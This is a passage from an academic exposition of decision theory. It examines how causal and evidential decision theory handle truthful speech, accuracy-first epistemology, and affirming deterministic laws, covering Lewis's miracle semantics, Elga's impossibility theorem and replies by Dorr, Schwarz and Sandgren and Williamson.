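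$$Cr(\text{coin is heads up}) = 0.9q + 0.4(1 - q) = 0.4 + 0.5q$$

and the expected utilities are

$$EU(\text{"heads"}) = 0.4 + 0.5q, \qquad EU(\text{"tails"}) = 0.6 - 0.5q$$

| Credence that he will say "heads" | EU of "heads" | EU of "tails" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | **0.60** |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | **0.55** |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | **0.65** | 0.35 |
| 1 | **0.90** | 0.10 |

Whichever answer Frank is sure he will give is the better one, so both "heads" and "tails" are stable. The two are equally good at q = 0.2, while "heads" is better above that value and "tails" is better below it. Frank could in principle stay at exactly 0.2, but the slightest change in q would favour one of the answers, so he would soon move away from it.

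In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, taking both boxes is better by the same amount whatever the agent expects to do. In *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions*, Hare and Hedden (2015) define "Decision Dependence" as the claim that what a person ought to do at a time sometimes depends on what she believes she will do at that time. This "ought" is relative to the person's beliefs. A hungry guest at a party ought in this sense to eat the delicious hors d'oeuvres even if, unknown to her, they will give her lethal botulism.

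Sobel's strictly causal formula also made Frank's answer depend on what he expected to say, but in that case his expectation was no evidence about L. In this case his expectation is good evidence about the coin, so it can reasonably affect his choice.

CDT allows him to settle on "tails", which is harder to accept. He knows that people who say "tails" are right 60% of the time and people who say "heads" are right 90% of the time. But if he is sure he will say "tails", he also thinks that the coin is probably tails up and that switching to "heads" would give him only a 40% chance of being right. He would need a prize worth more than 0.2 to switch. Someone who starts undecided, with q at 0.5, does not settle on "tails", because "heads" looks better to him from the start and becomes more attractive as he grows more confident of saying it.

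A causal theorist could add a rule that, among stable answers, Frank should give the one that has the higher expected utility when he is sure of giving it. Frank would then say "heads". But this rule compares 0.9 with 0.6, the same values the evidential theorist uses, and someone who thinks such values are irrelevant in Newcomb's problem would have to explain why they matter here.

Now let the predictor work against him. Whichever side it expects him to name, it places the coin the other way up with a chance of 0.9. The expected utilities become

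$$EU(\text{"heads"}) = 0.1q + 0.9(1 - q) = 0.9 - 0.8q, \qquad EU(\text{"tails"}) = 0.1 + 0.8q$$

If Frank is sure that he will say "heads", then "heads" is worth 0.1 and "tails" 0.9, so he should say "tails". As he becomes confident of saying "tails", "heads" starts to look better. He has a reason to change his mind unless q = 0.5, where each answer is worth 0.5. EDT assigns each answer a value of 0.1, so it ranks them equally.

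Tossing a coin of his own would let him be right half the time if the predictor couldn't foresee the result. But if the forecast is certain to be right however he decides, he will be right only 10% of the time.

The gap between 0.5 and 0.1 matters if he can also stay silent. Suppose silence is worth 0.3, and the predictor forecast what he would say if he spoke. Whatever credence he has about that forecast, at least one of the answers has an expected utility of 0.5 or more, so CDT always favours speaking over silence. Yet before he speaks, he is 90% confident that whatever he says will be false. For someone who wants to speak truly, that seems like an excellent reason to keep quiet. A causal theorist can reply that he isn't 90% confident that "heads" is false, or that "tails" is false, and those are the answers he can choose between. The reply is consistent, but it seems unlikely to persuade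 a truthful person. The objection would be just as strong if the prize for a correct answer were money, so it counts against CDT in general and not against its treatment of truth-telling.

### A question about the speaker's own truthfulness

Schwarz's *Two Puzzles About Truthfulness* pairs a puzzle about affirming the laws of nature with one about a witness who intends to answer every question truthfully, to the best of her knowledge. One of the questions is whether she has this intention. Obviously she should say yes, since she knows that she does. But under a theory that ranks options by what would come about, we also have to consider what would happen if she said no.

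It seems she would knowingly be giving a false answer. But someone who does that does not intend to answer every question truthfully, so her answer of "no" would be true after all.

If she knowingly answers this question truthfully, then she intends to answer every question truthfully, since she already intends to do so for all the others. The correct answer is then yes, and "no" is false.

Suppose her answer "no" is true but she believes it is false. She then lacks the intention to answer every question truthfully but believes she has it. The main problem is that she would have to believe both that she was giving a false answer and that she intended to give none, and she could hardly fail to notice the conflict. Schwarz objects instead that someone who believes she is giving a false answer can hardly intend to answer every question truthfully, but this only confirms that she lacks the intention,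 as the case requires.

Suppose instead that "no" is false but she believes it is true, because she has the intention but thinks she lacks it. Schwarz finds this consistent, and an unreflective witness who underestimated her own honesty might be in this position. But a witness who has followed the argument has concluded that "no" would be false, so she can hardly still believe it is true.

The puzzle arises only for a witness who is honest about everything else. If she planned to lie in answer to another question, she could say "no" and knowingly tell the truth. Without such a plan, her "no" amounts to "I am not trying to answer this question truthfully", which resembles the liar paradox, the sentence that describes itself as false. "Yes" causes no such trouble, but it gives the court little information, since a witness who planned to lie throughout would probably say it too.

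If the question is about the intention she had just before answering, then "no" is an ordinary lie, because she intended to answer truthfully and gave up that intention to say "no". The puzzle arises only if the question is about the intention with which she answers it. But whether she is trying to answer this question truthfully is not distinct from her choice of answer, so it can't serve as a state in Lewis's sense, and we can't use the usual decision table.

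She can still choose without one, because "yes" gives her everything she wants. But if someone offered her money to say "no", she would need to know how much she would lose by saying it, and none of the four descriptions includes that. Caring about sincerity instead of truth would not help, because the argument also rules out each view about whether she would believe her answer.

She could take the money and say "no", and there would then be a fact of the matter, but she might have no definite belief about whether her answer was true. Schwarz does not discuss this possibility. His four cases are exhaustive only if she believes her answer is true or believes it is false, and someone who blurts out an answer to a confusing question may believe neither.

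### Valuing true beliefs

Philosophers who value accurate beliefs face a similar problem. According to accuracy-first epistemology, the fundamental good for a set of credences is to be close to the truth. Hilary Greaves challenged this view in 2013 with a case that Konek and Levinstein describe. A woman sees a child playing on the grass in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse and can read her mind. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is x, each of the ten has a chance of 1 − 0.5x of coming out to play.

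If she believes her eyes, x is 1 and each of the ten has a chance of 0.5 of coming out. If she can get herself to be certain that no child is there, all ten will come out, and she can be certain of that too. Suppose we add up her quadratic penalties for the eleven propositions, and she matches her other credences to the chances. Her expected total is

$$(1 - x)^2 + 10(1 - 0.5x)(0.5x) = 1 + 3x - 1.5x^2$$

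This is 2.5 when x is 1, and falls steadily to 1 as x drops to 0, so she would be more accurate overall if she denied what she could plainly see. Other measures of accuracy can give a different result in this case, but Konek and Levinstein note that for every measure there is some case in which giving up accuracy about one proposition increases accuracy overall.

Greaves argues that any plausible accuracy-first theory will approve of taking the bribe, although our ordinary idea of rational belief forbids it. She concludes that rational belief is not a matter of getting the best results, or at least that accuracy-first epistemology doesn't capture it. Konek and Levinstein respond by distinguishing the act of adopting a belief from the state of having it. If the woman wants only accuracy, she does best to take the bribe, but she would be irrational to hold the resulting belief. They judge acts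 by their effects and beliefs by how well they fit the world. They say that even if God's belief that there is light causes there to be light, its epistemic value lies in its being true, not in what it caused.

They compare states of belief using the woman's present credences, without supposing that she adopts any of the states. She can see the child, so a state that assigns a credence of 0 to the child's presence does badly.

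A statement is an act, but like a belief it also represents the world as being a certain way. Judging statements by the method for beliefs would remove the reason to make one's words true, but it misjudges some statements. If Frank thinks there is a 1% chance that he will break the vase, his announcement that he will break it would get credit for only a 1% chance of truth, even if he would be certain to break it after the announcement. The same method gives "I am speaking" a value of only 0.1 if Frank is 10% confident that he will be speaking at noon, although he is certain to speak truly if he says it then. This happens because the method has to ignore the fact that he would be making the statement, and sometimes that fact alone settles whether the statement is true.

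So it is better to judge Frank's statements as acts. Konek and Levinstein's formula for the value of an act takes account of his desire to speak truly, although their description of that value as causal influence seems to leave it out. The formula multiplies the value of each world by the credence in it and by the factor by which supposing the act raises or lowers that credence. In the library example, Frank's credence that he would say yes and be right was 0.56, and it rose to 0.80 on the supposition that he said yes. The formula gives 0.56 × (0.80/0.56) × 1 = 0.8, the same value as before. Konek and Levinstein would treat the factor of 0.80/0.56, about 1.43, as a measure of causal impact, although that world gains credence simply because saying yes is part of it.

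Speech also differs from belief in what accepting the bribe would require. If Frank could ensure that ten later statements were true by saying "there is no child here", he would face the same kind of trade as when he could prevent five lies by telling one. He might refuse, but he could accept and still believe what he saw, whereas the woman in the garden would have to stop believing what she saw.

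Beliefs also come in degrees. Suppose that if someone's credence that a coin will land heads is x, its chance of landing heads is 1 − x. Only a credence of 0.5 matches the chance it produces, and she can have that credence. When the predictor works against Frank, he can be 50% confident that he will say "heads", but he has to say one thing or the other, and once he has said it he will think he was probably wrong.

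## Can a truthful causal decision theorist affirm deterministic laws?

Nothing Frank says can change the laws of nature, so a question about them should be as easy for a causal decision theorist as the question about the town library. In *Causal Decision Theory: A Counterexample* (2013), Arif Ahmed argues that it is harder if the laws are deterministic. Deterministic laws and the complete state of the world at one time together entail its state at every other time. Ahmed claims that his objection applies to every existing formulation of CDT, and that the theory can avoid it only by implying that free choice is impossible in a deterministic world.

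In *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, Williamson and Sandgren (2021) discuss a case in which a scientist, here called Frank, is about to publish a paper on whether a certain system of deterministic laws governs the universe. His arguments and experiments strongly support the system, and he has to end the paper by endorsing or denying it. He cares only about truth. Let D be the proposition that the system governs the universe, and let Frank's credence in D be 0.9.

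If a true answer is worth 1 and a false one 0, the ordinary calculation gives affirming D an expected utility of 0.9 and denying it 0.1. According to Elga's *Confession of a causal decision theorist* (2021), it seems obvious that Frank should affirm D, even before one adopts any decision theory. But the calculation assumes that D would be just as likely to be true whichever answer he gave, which is false on the most influential account of counterfactuals.

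### Small miracles

David Lewis gave this account in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (1979). He imagines a deterministic world in which Richard Nixon does not press a button that would start a nuclear war. He then compares four kinds of world in which Nixon does press it, to decide which is nearest to the original.

| Candidate | What happens | Match with the original past |
|---|---|---|
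| One small miracle | A few extra neurons fire in Nixon's brain, he presses the button, and war follows | Exact until just before he presses it |
| No miracle | Nixon presses the button in accordance with the original laws | Never exact, however far back we look |
| Two small miracles | Nixon presses the button, but the signal vanishes on its way to the rockets, leaving fingerprints and a slightly warm wire | Exact until just before he presses it |
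| A small miracle and a huge one | The signal vanishes, and so does every trace of what Nixon did | Exact until just before he presses it |

We ordinarily think that history would have been the same up to that moment and that war would then have followed, so Lewis wants the world with one small miracle to count as the closest. He gets this result by ranking four standards of similarity. The first and most important is to avoid large, widespread violations of law. The second is to match particular facts exactly over as much of space and time as possible, and the third is to avoid small violations. The fourth, approximate similarity, counts for little or nothing.

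The world without miracles is less close to the actual world because an exact match throughout the past matters more than avoiding one small violation of the laws. As McNamara explains, no world in which Nixon presses the button could keep both the past and the laws perfectly intact, because together they entail that he doesn't press it.

A miracle in Lewis's sense violates the laws of the original world, not the laws of the world in which it happens. Lewis holds that a law is at least a regularity without exceptions, so D is false in any world where something violates it. Elga includes the word "exceptionless" in D to block the reply that D could be true despite a few violations.

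For most purposes this makes no difference. Someone who wonders whether a cup would have broken if she had dropped it doesn't care whether a few neurons would first have fired unlawfully. But Frank's statement is about D itself, and one neuron firing unlawfully is enough to make D false.

### Why CDT favours denial

Williamson and Sandgren reconstruct Ahmed's argument using Lewis's account. Suppose Frank affirms D and D is true. In the nearest world where he denies D, a small miracle has occurred, so D is false and his denial is true. So he would have spoken truly with either answer.

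Suppose instead that Frank denies D, but would have spoken truly if he had affirmed it. Then D is true in the nearest world in which he affirms it, and that world has the same past as ours. D and this past entail that he affirms D. If D were also true in our world, he would affirm it here too, but he denies it. So D is false, and his denial is true.

Whenever affirming D would be speaking truly, then, so would denying it. Frank can work this out for himself, so his credences should satisfy

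$$Cr(\text{affirm} > \text{speaks truly}) \le Cr(\text{deny} > \text{speaks truly})$$

He cares only about speaking truly, so these credences are the expected utilities of his two answers in Gibbard and Harper's formula. Affirming D cannot have the higher expected utility, however confident he is of D.

In *Decision-making under determinism* (2014), Schwarz argues that denying D is the better choice. Frank is not certain of D, and if D is false, it would almost always still be false if he gave the other answer. Suppose he thinks he is equally likely to affirm or deny D, whether or not D is true.

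| What is actually the case | Credence | If he affirmed D | If he denied D |
|---|---|---|---|
| He affirms D, and D is true | 0.45 | speaks truly | speaks truly |
| He affirms D, and D is false | 0.05 | speaks falsely | speaks truly |
| He denies D, and D is true | 0.45 | speaks falsely | speaks falsely |
| He denies D, and D is false | 0.05 | speaks falsely | speaks truly |

Affirming D has an expected utility of 0.45, and denying it has 0.45 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.55. The two answers differ in utility only in the rows where D is false, so denial is better by Frank's credence that D is false, here 0.1, whatever he expects to say. If he were 99% confident of D, denial would still be better by 0.01.

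After denying D, Frank would think it 90% likely that he had spoken falsely. Schwarz imagines a colleague asking someone like Frank whether he accepts the evidence for D. Frank would have to say that he does, but that D would have been false if he had affirmed it, so he was going to speak falsely either way. He could add that a colleague who affirmed D should thank him for denying it, since otherwise she too would have spoken falsely. Schwarz doubts that this would satisfy her.

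The problem arises even if the agent has no intrinsic desire to speak truly. In McNamara's version, the agent chooses between two bets and wants only to win a dollar. The library example worked because the opening date was the same in the nearest worlds where Frank gave the other answer. If someone had paid him for a correct answer about D instead, the calculation would have gone wrong in the same way.

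### Denial without counterfactuals

The argument so far relies on a formula that uses counterfactuals and on Lewis's standards for evaluating them. Lewis's own formula uses dependency hypotheses, and its result depends on what each hypothesis K specifies. If K specifies only whether D is true, affirming D gets 0.9, as in the ordinary calculation. If K specifies what would be the case given each answer, by Lewis's standards, affirming gets 0.45 and denying 0.55. Williamson and Sandgren find it puzzling that two formulations of the same theory give different results.

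Ahmed also has an argument that does not mention counterfactuals. He thinks any theory worth calling causal must accept a principle he calls Weak Causal Dominance. Suppose an agent's only options are A and B, and any world in which she does A is at least as good for her as any world in which she does B that matches it in every particular fact causally independent of her choice. Under this principle, she may rationally do A.

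To apply this, take a world in which Frank affirms D and a world in which he denies it, with the same past. D can't be true in both, because D and the shared past would then entail the same answer in each. If D is true only in the world where he affirms it, he speaks truly in both. If D is true only in the world where he denies it, he speaks falsely in both. If D is true in neither, only his denial is true. Denying D is therefore never worse than affirming it, so the principle permits him to deny it.

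The phrase "particular fact" is the principle's weak point. Frank has no influence on the laws either, so a causal theorist might object that she never agreed to let them vary. But if the two worlds had to share their laws as well as their past, the principle could never compare his two answers in a world where D is true.

### A bet on the past

Ahmed's draft *Causal Decision Theory is false* contains a companion case about the past. Suzie is certain of determinism and must take one of two bets on P, the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws, determines that she takes Bet 2.

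| | P | not P |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | $10 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 | $1 | −$10 |

Bet 1 pays $9 more than Bet 2 whether or not P is true, and nothing Suzie does now can affect what happened in 10 million BC. CDT therefore favours Bet 1. But if she takes Bet 1, P is false and she loses $1, while if she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. Ahmed says everyone he asked, in philosophy seminars and in pubs, preferred Bet 2.

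He also argues that giving up determinism would not help. Suppose that, given the laws, a claim Q about the past has a 20% chance of being true if Suzie takes the first of two bets and an 80% chance if she takes the second. The first bet pays $3 if Q is true and loses $1 if it is false. The second pays $1 if Q is true and loses $3 if it is false. CDT favours the first bet because it pays $2 more whether or not Q is true, but people who take it lose 20 cents on average, while people who take the second gain 20 cents. The argument about affirming D, by contrast, needs determinism. If the laws left Frank's answer open, a world could have the same past and the same laws and differ only in what he said.

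In *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)* (2021), a commentary on Ahmed's book, Schwarz doubts that people's reactions to such bets are good evidence against CDT. If the bookmaker settles the bet by watching which one Suzie takes, her payment depends on her act rather than the past, so CDT also favours Bet 2. People can also easily misread P as saying only that something in the past will cause her to take Bet 2, a claim she can make false by taking Bet 1. Without these features, the case looks to Schwarz like Newcomb's problem, and his intuition, though not strong, is to take the option that CDT favours. But he shares Ahmed's intuition about affirming the laws.

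Elga's version of the case avoids these difficulties. Suppose Frank affirms D by raising his hand and denies it by not raising it. Let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900, together with D, entails that he raises his hand. H is entirely about 1900, so it could be true even if D is false and Frank doesn't raise his hand, just as a prediction can be made and turn out wrong.

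In the problem Elga calls "Newcomb on the past", Frank has the same options and credences as before, but he no longer cares about speaking truly. He strongly wants H to be true (worth M to him) and slightly prefers not to raise his hand (worth T).

| | H | not H |
|---|---|---|
| Raise hand | M | 0 |
| Don't raise hand | M + T | T |

If M is 1,000,000 and T is 1,000, these are the payoffs in Newcomb's problem, with H in place of the million in the blue box. Frank can't influence the state of the world in 1900, just as the chooser in Newcomb's problem can't influence the contents of the box. Whatever that state was, he is better off by T if he keeps his hand down. So for any positive M and T, anyone who takes both boxes for this reason should also say that Frank should keep his hand down.

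We can also use H to see quickly why holding the past fixed leads Frank to deny D when he cares about truth. If H is true, a denial is certain to be true, because D and H together entail that he affirms, while an affirmation is only probably true. If H is false, an affirmation is certain to be false, while a denial has at least a small chance of being true. Schwarz gives essentially this derivation. A causal theorist who holds the past fixed gets the verdict she wants in "Newcomb on the past", but the same method gives her the wrong verdict about D.

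### Elga's theorem

Elga proves that no theory of the kind he calls suppositional can both favour affirming D and favour keeping one's hand down in "Newcomb on the past". Suppositional theories rank options by expected utility, using probabilities from a supposition function, such as imaging or conditional credence. Elga requires only that the supposed credences obey the ordinary rules of probability and give the supposed option a credence of 1.

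Frank has the same credences in both problems, so one table of supposed credences serves for both:

| | H and D | H, not D | D, not H | neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposing he raises his hand | a | b | 0 | c |
| Supposing he does not | 0 | d | e | f |

Each row adds up to 1. The zeros mark impossible combinations. If H and D are both true, Frank raises his hand, so they can't both be true if he doesn't. And if D is true and he raises his hand, then the state of the world in 1900, together with D, entails that he raises it, so H is true.

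When Frank cares only about speaking truly, raising his hand gets him what he wants if D is true, and keeping it down does so if D is false. Affirming D is therefore worth a + 0 = a, and denying it is worth d + f. He should affirm D only if

$$a > d + f$$

In "Newcomb on the past", raising his hand is worth M(a + b). Keeping it down is worth Md for the chance that H is true, plus T, which he gets for certain. Keeping it down is better only if

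$$M(a + b) < Md + T$$

or, rearranging,

$$a + b - d < \frac{T}{M}$$

This has to hold for all positive values of M and T, and T/M can be as small as we like. So a + b − d cannot be above 0, which gives

$$a \le d - b$$

Combining this with the condition for affirming D gives

$$d + f < a \le d - b$$

so that

$$b + f < 0$$

But b and f are probabilities, and probabilities cannot be negative. No suppositional theory gives both verdicts.

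Frank's earlier numbers show how the verdicts differ. Suppose that if D is false, H is as likely as not, whatever he does. The table compares the credences from Lewis's small miracles, which keep the past fixed, with those from keeping D fixed.

| | H and D | H, not D | D, not H | neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past fixed: supposing he raises his hand | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Past fixed: supposing he does not | 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
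| D fixed: supposing he raises his hand | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| D fixed: supposing he does not | 0 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

If we hold the past fixed, H has a credence of 0.5 whatever he does. In "Newcomb on the past", keeping his hand down is worth 501,000 and raising it 500,000, so he should keep it down, as a causal theorist would want. But denying D beats affirming it by 0.55 to 0.45. If we hold D fixed instead, affirming it wins by 0.90 to 0.10. H now has a credence of 0.95 if he raises his hand and 0.05 if he doesn't, so raising it is worth 950,000 and keeping it down only 51,000. These are the same figures that led evidential theorists to take only the blue box. Conditional credences give the same numbers here as holding D fixed, so EDT also gives the right answer about D and recommends raising one's hand.

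The proof requires the causal verdict to hold whatever the stakes. When M is 1,000,000 and T is 1,000, a theory could just about give both verdicts by setting a at 0.5005, c at 0.4995, d and e at 0.5, and b and f at 0. Affirming D would then beat denying it by 0.5005 to 0.5, and keeping his hand down would beat raising it by 501,000 to 500,500. But if M were 10,000,000, raising his hand would beat keeping it down by 5,005,000 to 5,001,000 on the same credences. The argument for keeping his hand down does not depend on the size of M, so a causal theorist can hardly accept it only for small prizes.

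### What the theorem covers

Before Elga, critics had examined versions of CDT one at a time, which he compares to whack-a-mole. His theorem covers EDT and the theories of Gibbard and Harper, Stalnaker, Lewis, Skyrms and Joyce. It also covers any future theory that uses a single supposition function, even if the theory introduces a new conditional or a new set of dependency hypotheses.

It doesn't cover Sobel's strictly causal formula, because that formula's weights don't always add up to 1. But the formula fails to represent Frank's desire even without deterministic laws.

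The theorem leaves open which claim to give up. One could deny that Frank should affirm D, deny that he should keep his hand down in "Newcomb on the past", or deny that the correct theory is suppositional. Elga, himself a causal decision theorist, finds all three claims appealing and does not choose between them.

A theory could also avoid the contradiction by using different supposition functions for different decisions, or by denying that both problems are genuine decisions. Another option is to give no verdict about affirming the laws. According to Schwarz, Ahmed himself points out that some versions of CDT do this, including one that Skyrms published in 1984. Such a theory does not require Frank to deny D, but it gives him no reason to affirm it.

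Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, points out two further assumptions. The first is that the agent starts with the same credences in both problems. Fusco thinks a causal theorist can reject this, and Elga concedes that it is slightly awkward. If Frank has the same credences but different desires in the two problems, then in at least one of them he must be mistaken or uncertain about what he wants, unless his credences don't cover his own desires at all. The second assumption is that the zeros in the table stay at zero when we suppose an act. This follows if propositions are sets of possible worlds, since no possible world contains an impossible combination, but a theory that also used impossible worlds would not have to accept it.

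### Why the past and the laws can't both stay fixed

Frank is certain that he can't influence H or D, so by the causal theorist's rule his credence in each should stay the same whichever act he supposes. Elga shows that no supposition function can satisfy this requirement if Frank thinks D is more likely than not.

Suppose that one did. If H keeps its credence, then

$$a + b = Cr(H) = d$$

and if D keeps its credence, then

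$$a = Cr(D) = e$$

The second row of the table adds up to 1, so d + e + f = 1. Replacing d with a + b, and e with a, gives

$$2a + b + f = 1$$

Since b and f are at least 0, a is at most 1/2, and a is Frank's credence in D.

The same result is easier to see in words. On the supposition that Frank raises his hand, D can be true only if H is, so D can be no more likely than H. On the supposition that he doesn't raise it, D can be true only if H is false, so D can be no more likely than not H. If his credence in D is 0.9, then his credences in H and not H must each be at least 0.9, which is impossible because they must add up to 1.

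According to Schwarz's 2014 post, the problem arises because facts that an agent cannot control may together entail a fact that she can control. Frank, for example, controls neither the past nor the laws, but together they may entail that he raises his hand, which is up to him. So an agent in a deterministic world cannot hold fixed everything she cannot influence and still consider more than one option.

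Giving the laws priority over the past would let Frank affirm D, but he would then run into trouble with a question about history. In Williamson and Sandgren's case "Betting on History", the agent is sure of determinism and has overwhelming evidence that the universe was once in a certain exact state. She has to affirm or deny that it was. Suppose she affirms it and is right. If she had denied it, the laws would have been the same but the past would have been different, so her denial would also have been true. By the same reasoning as before, denying never does worse than affirming. Williamson and Sandgren think this is just as bad as denying the laws, because in both cases the agent bets against something she is almost certain of.

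### Affirming the laws and the initial state together

Schwarz's hardest version of the puzzle combines the two questions. Suppose Frank has strong evidence for both D and H. He can affirm "D and H" by raising his hand or deny it by keeping his hand down, and he wants only to speak truly. Surely he should affirm it.

But if Frank keeps his hand down, D and H can't both be true, because together they entail that he raises it. His denial would therefore be certain to be true. In Elga's table, affirming the conjunction is worth a and denying it is worth d + e + f, which is 1, so denial is better unless a is also 1. This result follows because D and H have zero probability of both being true if he keeps his hand down. That probability is zero whether Frank supposes an act by asking what would have happened or by using conditional credences.

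EDT is therefore affected too. Suppose Frank is 90% confident of the conjunction. Since the conjunction entails that he raises his hand, he must be at least 90% confident that he will raise it. If he is 95% confident of that, his credence in the conjunction given that he affirms it is 0.90/0.95, or about 0.947, and his credence that it is false given that he denies it is 1. Conditional credences now favour denial, whereas they favoured affirming D alone by 0.9 to 0.1.

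In *Two Puzzles About Truthfulness*, Schwarz replaces H with B, a description of the universe's exact initial state. D and B together entail either that Frank affirms their conjunction or that he doesn't. If they entail that he affirms it, a denial is certain to be true. If they entail that he doesn't, an affirmation is certain to be false. The table gives the evidential expected utilities if his credence in the conjunction is 0.9 and he is 95% confident that he will answer as the conjunction entails.

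| What D and B entail | Affirm "D and B" | Deny "D and B" |
|---|---|---|
| Frank affirms it | 0.947 | **1** |
| Frank doesn't affirm it | 0 | **0.053** |

Denial is better in each row. If Frank knows which row he is in, denying the conjunction is less absurd than denying D alone. In the top row, he would speak truly by denying the conjunction, and he would know it. In the bottom row, affirming the conjunction would refute it. Fusco mentions a comparable case, in which the option is to raise one's hand faster than light. If that were the only way to affirm that nothing travels faster than light, even someone with excellent evidence for this claim should not affirm it.

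The advice is harder to accept if Frank doesn't know which answer D and B entail that he gives. No real scientist would know this, because she couldn't work out her own answer from the exact state of the early universe. Suppose he thinks each row equally likely. Affirming the conjunction would then be evidence that D and B entail that he affirms it. If he is also equally likely to affirm or deny it when it is false, his credence in the conjunction, given that he affirms it, is 0.45/0.50 = 0.9. His conditional credences then favour affirming it, by 0.9 to 0.1. Denial is better in each row, but an evidential theorist can refuse to infer that it is better overall, just as she refuses to infer that she should take both boxes because doing so is better whatever the blue box contains.

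However, Frank can have these credences only if he is uncertain about a matter of logic. If D and B entail that he affirms their conjunction, then there is no possible world in which D and B are true and he denies their conjunction. Under standard probability theory, his credence in that combination must be 0, whether or not he has worked out the entailment. An evidential theorist who wants him to affirm the conjunction must therefore let him give positive credence to something impossible. In his 2014 post, Schwarz wonders whether decision theorists should stop evaluating options by looking at possible situations in which the agent chooses them.

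## How can causal decision theory answer the deterministic cases?

According to Elga's theorem, no single way of supposing an act that uses only possible worlds can favour both affirming the deterministic laws D and keeping one's hand down in "Newcomb on the past". Some defenders of CDT let the past vary with the act. Others restrict dominance reasoning, the rule that an option is better if it has better results in every state. Still others hold different facts fixed in different problems, bring in impossible situations, or deny that Frank faces an ordinary decision.

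### Letting the past vary

Cian Dorr replaces Lewis's small miracles with small differences in the past. As McNamara describes Dorr's account, the nearest world in which Frank acts differently obeys the actual laws without exception, and its history differs from ours only in microscopic detail. When D is true, Frank would have spoken falsely if he had denied it, because some atoms would have been in slightly different places long before he was born but D would still have been true. Affirming D is therefore worth 0.9 and denying it 0.1.

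Dorr supports this account with a case about a philosopher of physics, also called Frank, who has devoted his career to defending D, which is true. He is debating Nancy, who wrongly thinks that D has isolated exceptions. By Lewis's standards, if someone had put a glass of water on Frank's lectern, a small miracle would have happened first, so D would have been false and Frank would have devoted his whole career to a mistake. It is hard to believe that whether Frank was right about D could depend on a glass of water.

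Schwarz turns this into a decision about whether to give $1,000 to charity. Suppose Frank is certain of D and 95% sure that he will keep the money. Let the good that the money would do be worth 5 to him, and a career devoted to a mistake −100. By Lewis's standards, if he is in fact going to keep the money, D would have been false if he had given it away. If he is in fact going to give it away, D would have been false if he had kept it. So

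$$EU(\text{give}) = 5 - 0.95 \times 100 = -90, \qquad EU(\text{keep}) = -0.05 \times 100 = -5$$

He should keep the money to avoid a mistake he is certain he has not made. By Dorr's standards, D is true whether he gives the money or keeps it, so giving is worth 5 and keeping is worth 0.

But Schwarz points out that Dorr's standards cause the same problem if Frank has devoted his life to a highly specific hypothesis about the past. If he had acted differently, the past would have been slightly different and the hypothesis would have been false, so the calculation again gives −90 and −5. The corresponding problem for speech is "Betting on History", in which someone has to affirm or deny that the universe was once in a certain exact state.

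Dorr can reply that the two cases are not equally bad. People spend their lives trying to discover the laws, but hardly anyone tries to discover the exact arrangement of atoms at some past time, so it does little harm to say that the arrangement would have been different. Williamson and Sandgren answer that this is a point about how people talk, and that a theory's fit with ordinary speech does not help someone who loses money by betting against a claim she is almost certain of. They add that causal theorists can hardly dismiss the case as far-fetched, since Newcomb's problem is far-fetched too.

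In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment adapts the bet Ahmed offered Suzie so that it also causes trouble for Dorr. Kment replaces the proposition about the actual laws with the proposition that the actual state of the universe at noon yesterday, together with whatever laws hold, entails that she takes Bet 2. By Dorr's standards, the laws would be the same whichever bet she took, so this proposition would have the same truth value either way. Bet 1 therefore looks better by $9, although, as in Ahmed's version, she is certain to lose money if she takes it.

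Dorr's standards hold D fixed, so they also favour raising one's hand in "Newcomb on the past". Schwarz objects to this kind of advice in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*. The past would have been as the agent wants if he raised his hand, but not because he raised it, so nobody could praise him for bringing it about. The act has no good results, and he slightly dislikes it for its own sake. Schwarz asks why we should then think the act is any good.

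This objection does not apply when Frank affirms D, because he wants to speak truly for its own sake. But it shows what a causal theorist has to accept in other cases to get the right answer about D. Ahmed goes further and denies that a theory based on non-causal dependence deserves to be called causal. Dorr would base the theory on judgements about Newcomb's problem and on the idea that a chooser should ask what would happen if she chose differently. Schwarz would still prefer Dorr's theory to EDT.

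### Counting only effects

Sobel's strictly causal formula is another way to handle the devoted life. By Lewis's standards, Frank's career would have been a mistake if he had given the money away, but the gift would not have caused the mistake. If only effects count, the mistake gets no weight and he is free to give. The same reasoning works for the hypothesis about the past by Dorr's standards.

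The strictly causal formula fails once Frank has a hearer. Suppose that Tim will believe whatever Frank says about D, and that Frank wants Tim's belief to be true. Frank plans to affirm D. By Lewis's standards, if he had denied it, D would have been false and Tim would have correctly believed that it was false. Frank's denial would have caused this true belief, so Schwarz concludes that the belief counts in favour of denial under the strictly causal formula, just as it does under the ordinary counterfactual formula. With the credences from before, affirming D is worth 0.45 and denying it 0.55. By this formula, Frank should tell Tim that D is false, although he is 90% confident that it is true. The same problem arises by Dorr's standards when Tim asks about the past.

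A strict causal theorist could reply that Frank's words would cause Tim's belief but not its truth. That would remove the bad advice, but it would also mean that Frank's wish for Tim to have true beliefs never affects what he should say, because telling Tim the truth about the town library would not cause his belief to be true either. The reply also doesn't help if Frank is betting on D. If he bet against D in a world where D was false, someone would pay him, and the payment would clearly be an effect of his bet.

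### Ignoring outcomes that would break the laws

Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, imagine that Simone can bet on a claim about the past. She wins a car worth $10,000 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. She is 99% confident that it is true. But she also knows that, if it is true, the past and the laws determine that she will not bet. CDT holds her credence fixed and values the bet at

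$$0.99 \times 10{,}000 - 0.01 \times 10 = 9{,}899.90$$

Yet if she bets, the only possible outcome is that she loses $10. Sandgren and Williamson accept that she would win the car if the claim were true and she bet. They think this counterfactual is irrelevant to her decision because winning would require a violation of the actual laws, and acting in the hope of that is wishful.

Their selective causal decision theory has three steps. Simone first crosses out each combination of an act and a state that she knows would break the laws. She then adjusts her credences separately for each act, by conditionalizing on the states that remain for it. Finally she calculates expected utility in the usual way:

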